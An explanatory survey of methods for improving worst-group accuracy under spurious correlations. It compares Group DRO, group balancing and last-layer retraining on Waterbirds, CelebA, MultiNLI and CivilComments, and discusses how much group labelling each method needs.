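# Choosing a method for worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations: known groups, a small labelled set, or inferred groups

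## Spurious correlations, groups and the three families of method

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a label and an input feature that holds in most of the training data but does not determine the label. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) recounts a case in which neural networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens that appeared in chest X-rays from particular hospitals. Such a classifier can score well on average but fail on inputs where the association does not hold. Researchers have proposed many remedies, which differ mainly in how much of the data someone must first label for the misleading feature.

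### Why ordinary training fails on Waterbirds

The usual illustration is Waterbirds, an image data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

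The bird is the core feature, which always determines the label. The background is the spurious attribute, which usually goes with the label but does not determine it. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, which are rare in training and have a background usually associated with the other label.

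The counts below come from *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024). *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) measured the accuracies for an ordinarily trained network.

| Group | Training images | Validation images | Test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 72.6% |
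| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 96.3% |

Some papers attach the training counts to the wrong groups. Kirichenko and colleagues give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water and 56 as the number of landbirds on water, as do Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) makes the same error. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the data set, name waterbirds on land as the group of 56. Liu and colleagues also put waterbirds at 23% of the training images, which fits 1,113 out of 4,795 and not the 3,682 that the swapped counts imply. The mistake swaps the bird and the background together, so it reverses the class balance but leaves the strength of the correlation unchanged. This matters for class balancing, which makes every class count equally and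 so gives extra weight to the rarer class, which is waterbirds.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts a network's weights to minimize the average loss over the training examples, so each group influences the result in proportion to its size. Landbirds on land make up 73% of those examples and waterbirds on land 1.2%. A classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly but get every image in the two minority groups wrong. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that ERM favours the spurious attribute when it is both strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn than the core feature. This reflects neural networks' underlying tendency to favour simple patterns, known as simplicity bias.

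That leaves 240 training images whose background is typical of the wrong class. A large network can fit these too, but by memorizing them. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly, and its accuracy on the worst test group was only 60.0%. Idrissi and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with one spurious feature, one core feature and 1,200 noise features. The ERM classifier separated the majority examples by the spurious feature and memorized the minority examples by their noise, which did not help it classify new data. Preventing memorization does not solve the problem either. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while average test accuracy stayed at 95.7%.

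A simple model makes the trade explicit. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) treats the network's internal features in each group as a Gaussian cloud, with the same spread for every group, and takes the extreme case in which the training data contain only the two majority groups. Changing the bird shifts the centre of the cloud by one fixed vector, and changing the background shifts it by another. ERM then yields a linear classifier whose direction is the sum of the two vectors, rescaled by the shared covariance. Let c be the shift that the bird produces along this direction and s the shift that the background produces, both in standard deviations. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the error rates are:

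- majority groups: Φ(−(c + s)/2)
- minority groups: Φ(−(c − s)/2)

The background adds to the classifier's margin where it agrees with the bird and subtracts the same amount where it disagrees. If c is 3 and s is 2, accuracy is 99.4% on the majority groups and 69.1% on the minority groups. Once s exceeds c, the classifier does worse than chance on the minority groups. The pattern resembles the measured one, although the assumptions are strong and real training sets usually contain at least a few minority examples.

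### Average and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of all examples that a classifier gets right. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy over all groups. On Waterbirds the average needs a convention, because Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so as to have enough rare cases to measure. They compute accuracy in each test group and then weight the groups by their shares of the training set. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) follows the same rule. Applied to the accuracies in the table, it gives

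(3,498 × 99.3% + 184 × 73.3% + 56 × 72.6% + 1,057 × 96.3%) / 4,795 = 97.3%.

The worst-group accuracy of the same network is 72.6%, nearly 25 points lower. The average barely reflects this because the two minority groups together make up only 5% of its weight. If every test image counted equally, the average would be 85.9%, so average accuracies on Waterbirds are comparable between papers only where the weighting is the same. Worst-group accuracy does not have this problem, but it is measured on few images. With 642 test images of waterbirds on land, a score of 72.6% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

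### CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments

Three other data sets are common in this literature. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to predict whether the person is blond. Gender is the spurious attribute. In the training set, 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The test set has 180 images of them, so one image changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

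Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, because 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions. The smallest of the six groups, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

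The smallest group is not always the one with the lowest accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with ERM on MultiNLI had 80.4% accuracy on the smallest group but 67.9% on a slightly larger one, neutral pairs with a negation word.

CivilComments contains about 450,000 online comments, which a classifier must label as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. Researchers score this data set in two ways that group the comments differently, so the size of the smallest group depends on which one they use.

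The first way comes from the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), and *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes it. It takes eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White), divides the comments that mention each one into toxic and non-toxic, and reports the lowest accuracy among the resulting 16 groups. These groups overlap, since one comment may mention both women and Muslims. The second way merges the eight identities into a single attribute, whether a comment mentions any of them, and so produces four non-overlapping groups. The smallest has 12,731 training comments, all toxic and with no mention of an identity. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* reports that the smallest group has 1,003 comments when the eight identities are kept apart.

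The two scores measure different things. A comment that mentions no identity belongs to none of the 16 overlapping groups, so the smallest merged group, which contains only such comments, does not affect the first score. Some papers also train on one set of groups and score on the other. Group DRO needs each example to fall into exactly one group, so it cannot train on the overlapping groups directly. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it on the four merged groups and scored it on the 16. To compare two results on CivilComments, a reader has to know which groups each paper used for training and which for scoring.

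### The three families and their labels

A group label gives the value of the spurious attribute for one example, such as the background in one bird image. Together with the class label, it determines the example's group. Group labels take a lot of work to collect, because someone must first identify the spurious attribute and then annotate each example. In CivilComments, this means marking every identity mentioned in each comment. The three families of method differ in how many group labels they require.

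Known-group methods need a group label on every training example. The standard one is Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss.

Validation-group methods need only a small group-labelled set, which they use to fit part of the model or a predictor of groups. In deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues use last-layer retraining. They freeze the features of a network trained with ERM and fit a new final linear layer on group-balanced held-out data.

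Group-inference methods guess the groups of examples that lack group labels, then train on the guesses. The guesses can be as crude as those in Just Train Twice (Liu et al.), which only splits the training examples into those a first ERM model misclassified and those it got right. A second round of training then gives the misclassified examples more weight.

This division is not entirely clean, because researchers can use a small group-labelled validation set in two ways. In fitting, they use the group labels to set the model's weights. In selection, they train many versions of a model with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), save checkpoints along the way, and keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Labels used only for selection are selection-only labels, which affect which version the researchers report but not the weights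 of any one version.

Most group-inference methods still use group labels, though only for model selection, so the families overlap. Just Train Twice needs no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues chose its learning rate, the length of its first round and the extra weight on misclassified examples by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. Idrissi and colleagues state that every method in their comparison, including plain ERM, requires such a set for model selection. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* likewise selects every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that its summary lists as using no group labels. Label access therefore depends on the experiment as much as on the method. Differences in label access are probably one reason why ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0% in the experiment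 of Sagawa and colleagues described above, where training ran to convergence, and 72.6% in that of Liu and colleagues, who tuned ERM with group labels too.

Published classifications do not always separate the two uses. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) groups Just Train Twice with deep feature reweighting as methods that rely on validation group labels, although only the second fits weights on them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a borderline case. Its method trains a network once on the ordinary training set, but weights each training example by how well it matches a reference distribution built from group-labelled validation data. No layer is trained on the validation examples, but their group labels still affect the network's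 weights, so this counts as fitting.

A few methods use no group labels at all. ExMap computes heatmaps showing which pixels contribute to a network's predictions, clusters the heatmaps, and treats the clusters as groups. When Chakraborty and colleagues combined it with last-layer retraining, they used worst-group accuracy on these inferred groups to choose the strength of the penalty on the new layer. They took other settings from the papers whose methods they built on, and settings from work on the same data sets may reflect some of what earlier researchers learned from group labels.

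The Waterbirds validation set is also easier to tune on than most. It contains 133 waterbirds on land because Sagawa and colleagues constructed it that way; a random sample of the same size, with the training set's proportions, would contain about 14. They warn that tuning for worst-group accuracy on a sample that skewed would probably be harder and noisier. Someone who plans to label a small set, whether for fitting or for selection, should therefore work out how many examples it will contain from the rarest group.

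| Group labels available | What they are used for | Example | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every training example | Fitting the whole model, and usually selection | Group DRO | Group-known |
| On a small set used for fitting | Fitting part of the model, and often selection | Deep feature reweighting | Validation-group |
| Selection-only labels | Choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints | Just Train Twice | Group-inference |
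| None | Nothing | ExMap | Group-inference |

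## When every training example has a group label

When the spurious attribute of every training example is labelled, training can target the worst group directly. The main method is Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in its present form in 2019. Earlier researchers had used the same objective for shifts in class proportions and in data sources, but not for large networks that can fit their training data perfectly. Two simpler methods balance the groups, one by discarding examples and the other by weighting them, and then minimize the average loss.

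### How Group DRO works

Let θ stand for the network's weights and L_g(θ) for the average training loss in group g. Instead of the overall average, Group DRO minimizes the largest of these group losses:

minimize over θ the value of max_g L_g(θ)

The worst group can change from one training step to the next, which makes this maximum awkward to minimize directly. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked out the worst group at every step, was sometimes unstable. They therefore replaced the maximum with a weighted sum, q₁L₁ + … + q_mL_m, in which the group weights q are non-negative and add up to one. The highest value this sum can take is the largest group loss, which it reaches when that group has all the weight. Training can then alternate between shifting weight towards groups with high loss and reducing the weighted loss. Each step goes as follows:

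1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the loss on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
4. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, with the learning rate multiplied by the group's weight.

In practice, each step uses a batch of examples, so several group weights can change at once. Suppose the four Waterbirds groups each start with a weight of 0.25 and a batch produces the made-up losses below. The step size η is 0.1, the value Idrissi and colleagues used.

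| Group | Loss | exp(0.1 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.236 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 1.083 | 0.253 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.5 | 1.162 | 0.271 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 1.030 | 0.240 |

A single update changes the weights little, but the updates compound. If the losses stayed the same for 20 updates, waterbirds on land would have 71.5% of the weight, compared with 1.2% under ERM, and landbirds on land would have 4.3%. In real training, the extra weight improves the network's fit to waterbirds on land, so their loss falls. Once all groups have equal losses, every weight grows by the same factor, so the weights are unchanged after renormalization.

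Sagawa and colleagues found that the extra bookkeeping added less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data). They also proved that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the evidence is experimental.

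### Why Group DRO needs regularization

The group weight update depends on differences between the groups' training losses. A large network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero. Then exp(η × loss) is about 1 for every group, so the group weights stop changing, and the gradients are also close to zero. The network's average and worst-group training losses are both nearly as low as possible, even if it fits the minority examples only by memorizing them.

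Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and Group DRO by training models to convergence with standard settings. They trained ResNet-50, a common image network, for 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and the language model BERT for 20 epochs on MultiNLI. Both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy on the worst group. Their worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% on CelebA, and Group DRO was less than a percentage point ahead on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in general, but on Waterbirds Group DRO scored 76.9% and ERM 60.0%.

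The remedy is regularization, which restricts the network so that it doesn't fit the training data perfectly. One form is a stronger L2 penalty, which adds a coefficient times the sum of the squared network weights to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised this coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Another is early stopping, for which they trained the image networks for one epoch and BERT for three. The table gives worst-group test accuracies.

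| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: Group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: Group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| Strong L2 penalty and group-size adjustment | – | 90.5% | – | 87.8% | – | – |

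Regularization on its own makes ERM worse on both image data sets, because a restricted network minimizes average loss by making most of its errors in small groups. Group DRO distributes the errors differently, and with the strong L2 penalty its worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.5%, compared with 35.7% for ERM. Sagawa and colleagues also tried seven penalty strengths on BERT, but none improved on having no penalty, so the gain on MultiNLI came from early stopping alone.

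Even a regularized network generalizes worse on small groups. In the Waterbirds experiment with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point below in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, which worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The term does not depend on the network, so it contributes no gradient of its own, but it shifts group weight towards small groups even when their training loss is not the highest.

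The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points. At C = 4, the adjustment was too strong on Waterbirds, and accuracy rose for the small groups but fell for landbirds on land.

When Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties, stopping times and adjustments together, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. They chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set, so their procedure needs group labels for both training and validation.

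### Subsampling and reweighting groups

Group subsampling discards randomly chosen examples until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains on what remains. This leaves 224 images in Waterbirds (four groups of 56), or 4.7% of the training set. It leaves 3.4% of the training set in CelebA and 4.4% in MultiNLI.

Group reweighting keeps all the data but gives each group the same total influence. One version divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, and another draws from every group with equal probability. The weights depend only on group sizes, not on losses as in Group DRO, so reweighting keeps emphasizing a small group even when it is easy to fit. In the same search as above, Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting scored 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, a few points below Group DRO. On MultiNLI it scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, apparently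 because it overemphasized the rarest group.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, some set of fixed weights leads to the same solution as Group DRO. For neural networks, such weights may not exist, and finding them would require solving the Group DRO problem first.

Subsampling and reweighting can produce different classifiers, even though both remove the association between label and spurious attribute from the training objective. The simulation by Idrissi and colleagues from the previous section shows why. They trained a logistic regression after multiplying the spurious feature by 4, the core feature by 1 and the 1,200 noise features by 20. This scaling makes the spurious feature much faster to learn than the core feature, and the noise features make the training examples easy to memorize. A classifier that used only the core feature would still misclassify only about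 one example in 100 billion.

ERM does not produce a classifier that relies on the core feature, but subsampling does, because the spurious feature no longer predicts the label once the groups are equal in size. Reweighting does too, but only if training stops at the right time. With further iterations, worst-group test accuracy declines.

If a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, logistic regression without regularization gradually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. The examples closest to the boundary determine this classifier, and multiplying their losses by any positive number does not change which ones are closest. Reweighting therefore affects the course of training, but the model still approaches the same classifier as under ERM. Subsampling changes the final classifier because it removes examples,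 including some near the boundary.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains why the maximum-margin classifier tends to use the spurious feature. This classifier has the smallest weights of all those that fit the training data with a given margin, and memorizing an example takes extra weight. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorize only the minority examples, while one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorize a constant fraction of all the examples, which takes more weight when the majority groups are large. Subsampling shrinks the majority groups, so the core-feature classifier has far fewer examples to memorize. For a linear model with at least 99.95% of the examples in majority groups, the paper proves that worst-group error is at least two thirds when there are enough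 noise features, with or without reweighting.

The same pattern appeared in image networks of different widths trained on CelebA, all versions of ResNet-10, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. With reweighting, the narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while the widest ones, which fitted the training data perfectly, scored below 40%. With subsampling, a wide network trained on 3.4% of the data reached 84.9%.

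Idrissi and colleagues point out that early stopping helps reweighting partly by turning it into a kind of subsampling. If one epoch on CelebA consists of 162,770 draws split equally among the four groups, each of the 1,387 blond men is drawn about 29 times, but only 43% of the 71,629 non-blond women are drawn at all.

### What the three methods cost

Idrissi and colleagues compared the three methods on four data sets. For each method and data set, they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters and chose the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. The first four columns below give worst-group test accuracies. The last gives the average change across the data sets when the researchers considered only models with weak regularization and no early stopping.

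| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Minutes per epoch (median) | Change with weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 33 | −12.0 points |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 5 | −1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 39 | −10.3 points |

The difference between subsampling and Group DRO is statistically significant only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic there. Negation words appear in only 7% of the training pairs, so a classifier has to learn other features, and discarding 96% of the data makes that harder. On the other three data sets, subsampling did about as well as Group DRO, and they recommend trying subsampling first.

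The labelling cost is the same for all three methods, because even the examples that subsampling will discard need group labels first.

Subsampling saves computation by discarding data, but the saving per epoch overstates the difference because it needs more epochs to reach its best model. On Waterbirds, that took about 175 epochs, compared with 3 for reweighting and 6 for Group DRO. At 224 images per epoch, subsampling had processed about 39,000 images by then, more than either of the other methods had by its best epoch. Complete training runs, which researchers need to find the best epoch, still take less computation with subsampling, leaving time to try more hyperparameters.

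Group DRO has the most hyperparameters to tune, because it adds the step size η and, with the group-size adjustment, the constant C. In practice it does not seem especially sensitive to tuning. Idrissi and colleagues' five best runs were within two points of one another on every data set, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists simple tuning among the method's advantages. The exception is regularization, including the stopping time, which both Group DRO and reweighting need.

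Average accuracy usually falls too. In Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 joint search, Group DRO lost 3.5 points of average accuracy relative to ERM on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. Reweighting lost between 1.6 and 2.0 points on each dataset. The losses can be larger when the spurious correlation is very strong. In one experiment in the 2026 reproducibility study, a network misclassified nearly all minority examples before correction. Group DRO got about half of them right, but reduced accuracy and confidence on the majority groups.

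### When the groups do not match the problem

All three methods help only if the groups separate examples where the spurious attribute is misleading from those where it is not. Suppose the four Waterbirds groups were defined by bird type and whether the bird faces left or right. Roughly 95% of the images in each group would still show the usual background for that type of bird. A classifier that used only the background would therefore be about 95% accurate in every group. The group losses would be similar, so Group DRO would have almost no disparity to correct. Balancing these groups would not remove the correlation between bird type and background either.

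Group DRO can work well with labels for an attribute closely related to the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with a label for wearing lipstick in place of the gender label. They also added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still scored 78.9% on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender label and 37.8% for ERM. This is encouraging for someone who can label only a proxy, but lipstick is a close proxy for gender in photographs of celebrities, so the experiment is little evidence of how well weaker proxies would work.

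Group DRO cannot train directly on overlapping groups, such as the 16 in CivilComments. One solution is to make a separate group for every combination of attributes, but eight identities and two classes give 512 combinations, many of which would contain few comments or none. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes the more general point that each additional spurious correlation makes the groups smaller. Subsampling is affected most, because the size of the smallest group determines how much data remains.

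The other solution, merging the identities, can hide poor accuracy on comments about one of them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* reports a worst-group accuracy for Group DRO of 80.4% on the four merged groups and 70.6% on the 16 groups that keep the identities separate. The two figures come from different experiments, so the choice of groups may not explain the whole gap.

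Even correct group labels may not be enough if the few minority examples in training are unrepresentative. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this by changing which blond men appear in CelebA, so that none of those in the training set wore glasses and all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%.

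### Extensions of Group DRO from 2025

Jo and colleagues' own method keeps the Group DRO weights but, at each training step, shifts each example's internal features (the inputs to the network's final layer) in the direction that raises the loss, by up to ε/√n_g. Small groups therefore get larger shifts, by the same square-root rule as in the group-size adjustment. The network has to correctly classify both the minority examples it was trained on and others near them.

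On the altered CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 59.8% to 72.1%. On the original versions of CelebA, Waterbirds and a coloured-digit data set, the gain over Group DRO was about one percentage point or less. The method is therefore mainly useful to someone who expects the minority group to look different after deployment. It also adds a hyperparameter, ε.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) adds a penalty on the network's internal features to the Group DRO loss. The method, SCER, computes the average feature vector of each group. Differences between backgrounds within the same class give a spurious direction, and differences between classes on the same background give a core direction. SCER then measures how strongly the final layer depends on each direction and minimizes

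Group DRO loss + λ_spur × (dependence on the spurious direction) − λ_core × (dependence on the core direction).

This follows from the Gaussian model in the previous section, where the error on minority groups was Φ(−(c − s)/2). The penalty is meant to reduce s, the shift that the background produces, and increase c, the shift that the bird produces. Group DRO affects both only indirectly, by reweighting the groups' losses.

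SCER's gain over Group DRO depends on which Group DRO result it is compared with. In the SCER paper's main comparison, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.2% for SCER and only 78.6% for Group DRO, but the Group DRO figure comes from a 2023 benchmark, and Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 91.4% with the method in 2019. SCER beats a version of Group DRO with early stopping by 1.0 point on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA, 2.5 on CivilComments with merged groups and 4.4 on MultiNLI. But that version reaches only 73.5% on MultiNLI, while Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues both obtained about 78% with plain Group DRO, which matches SCER's 77.9%. SCER therefore probably improves only slightly on a well-tuned Group DRO on the standard data sets.

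The evidence for SCER is stronger where minority examples are extremely scarce. ColorMNIST is a data set of handwritten digits with colour as the spurious attribute. A quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong, so accuracy cannot go much above 75%. When colour agreed with the label in 95% of the training images, Group DRO scored 70.7% on the worst group and SCER 72.8%. Using either half of SCER's penalty alone gave 71.6%. At 99% agreement, where the smallest group had 138 images, Group DRO scored 38.7% and SCER 56.0%. When one group was missing from the training set, the scores were 44.1% and 59.6%. Group DRO cannot make up for a missing group by reweighting, but SCER can still estimate the effect of colour from the other class. SCER takes about 8% more time per training step than Group DRO and has two more hyperparameters to tune, λ_spur and λ_core.

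## When only a small set has group labels

Validation-group methods either refit the network's final layer on their small labelled set, or use the set to train a second model that predicts the spurious attribute and then run Group DRO on the predicted groups. In most experiments the small set is all or part of the standard validation set, which has 1,199 images in Waterbirds and 19,867 in CelebA.

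### What an ordinarily trained network has learned

Refitting the final layer can help only if the layers below it already represent the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and testing it on both the normal test images and copies with plain grey backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the normal images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5% on the grey images, so the ordinary network recognised birds nearly as well as one trained without background cues. It did worse on normal images because its final layer gave the background too much weight.

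The same held when Kirichenko and colleagues built a training set with no minority examples. Worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% on normal images but was still 94% on grey ones.

These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have been good at recognising birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. A second experiment used small networks without pretraining. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the spurious attribute. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was harder to learn and was either another digit, a piece of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck. When the top half agreed with the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A logistic regression fitted to their internal features on group-balanced data could still recover the core feature well for digits and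 clothing, but not for cars and trucks. When the top half disagreed with the label in 1% of training images, this worked for all three. Refitting is therefore unlikely to work well when the core feature is much harder to learn than the spurious one and the training set has no such exceptions.

### Refitting the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) turns that logistic regression into a training method:

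1. Train a network with ERM on the whole training set, using class labels only.
2. Freeze the network, discard its final layer, and compute the features of every example in the group-labelled set. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset, with all examples from the smallest group and equally many random ones from each other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from the features, with an L1 penalty (a coefficient times the sum of the weights' absolute values).
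5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are ten sets of weights, and average them.

On Waterbirds, the smallest groups in the validation set have 133 images, so each balanced subset has 532. That is far fewer than the number of features, so many different classifiers would fit the subset perfectly. The L1 penalty favours classifiers that set most weights to zero, and Kirichenko and colleagues chose it so that the new layer could drop irrelevant features. Sparsity may not be essential, because LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) observed similar performance with an L2 penalty in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. Averaging ten fits uses more of the data than a single fit. On CelebA, each balanced subset contains only 728 of the 19,867 validation images. All 182 blond men are in every subset, but the other images vary between subsets.

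The penalty strength is the only hyperparameter in the second stage. Kirichenko and colleagues tune it by splitting the labelled set in half, then refit on the full set. Once the features are available, fitting takes minutes on a single GPU even with 1.2 million images. Unlike Group DRO, DFR can also handle the overlapping groups of CivilComments, by counting each comment towards the smallest group that contains it.

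Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) developed a similar method, CROIS, at the same time in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. CROIS also freezes ERM features, but it trains the new final layer with Group DRO instead of fitting it to balanced subsets. By default, it uses half of the labelled set to fit this layer and half to choose a checkpoint. The ERM stage needs no group labels, even for selection, because the network with the highest average validation accuracy usually had the best features.

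In one set of experiments, Nguyen and colleagues trained the features on 70% of the training set and used the other 30%, with group labels, for the second stage. The table gives worst-group accuracies for different second stages.

| Second stage | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, group reweighting | 87.1% | 85.0% | 67.0% | 56.4% |
| Last layer, group subsampling | 81.1% | 86.1% | 64.0% | 59.3% |
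| Last layer, Group DRO | 90.2% | 90.4% | 78.0% | 69.1% |
| Whole network, Group DRO | 79.8% | 78.3% | 75.1% | 69.1% |

Group DRO did better when applied to the last layer than to the whole network on three of the four data sets. A single layer has much less capacity to memorize a few minority examples, which strong regularization had to prevent in the previous section. The low score for subsampling on Waterbirds is weak evidence about DFR, because 30% of the training set contains only about 17 waterbirds on land, whereas DFR had 133 and averaged ten fits.

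Both methods fit the last layer on examples held out from the first stage of training. When Nguyen and colleagues reused the ERM training data for the second stage, worst-group accuracy was 75.2% on Waterbirds and 69.2% on CelebA, compared with 89.6% and 90.6% when they used a separate 30% of the data. They attribute the gap to memorization. Memorized minority examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, as in Group DRO without regularization, and their features may differ from those of new examples from the same group.

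### Why the balance of the labelled set matters

But using unseen data is not enough. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, separated the effect of holding data out from the effect of balancing it. They defined the group ratio as the size of the minority groups divided by the size of the majority groups. They removed examples to set this ratio to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they trained ERM on both sets together.

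Last-layer retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and it did worse when the held-out ratio was lower. Its accuracy at a given held-out ratio was close to that of ERM trained at the same ratio. The correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.99 on CivilComments and averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds. The match was looser on CelebA, where the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.93. The main pattern recurred on both image data sets with a different kind of network, a Swin Transformer.

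Hill and colleagues had expected another explanation, based on feature collapse, but the features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. In very long training, the features of each class can collapse onto a single point, which majority examples would dominate. Hill and colleagues thought that held-out data that had not collapsed might then yield a fairer classifier.

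The Waterbirds validation set, unlike the training set, splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so refitting the last layer on it uses data that are balanced within each class, even if the group labels are ignored. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer with class balancing alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.6%, about the same as the 92.4% of their version of DFR. On CelebA, where men make up 6% of the blond people in both the training and validation sets, class balancing alone scored 73.7% and DFR 87.0%. A method's success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that it will work with a small random sample of someone's own data, which would be as unbalanced as the training set.

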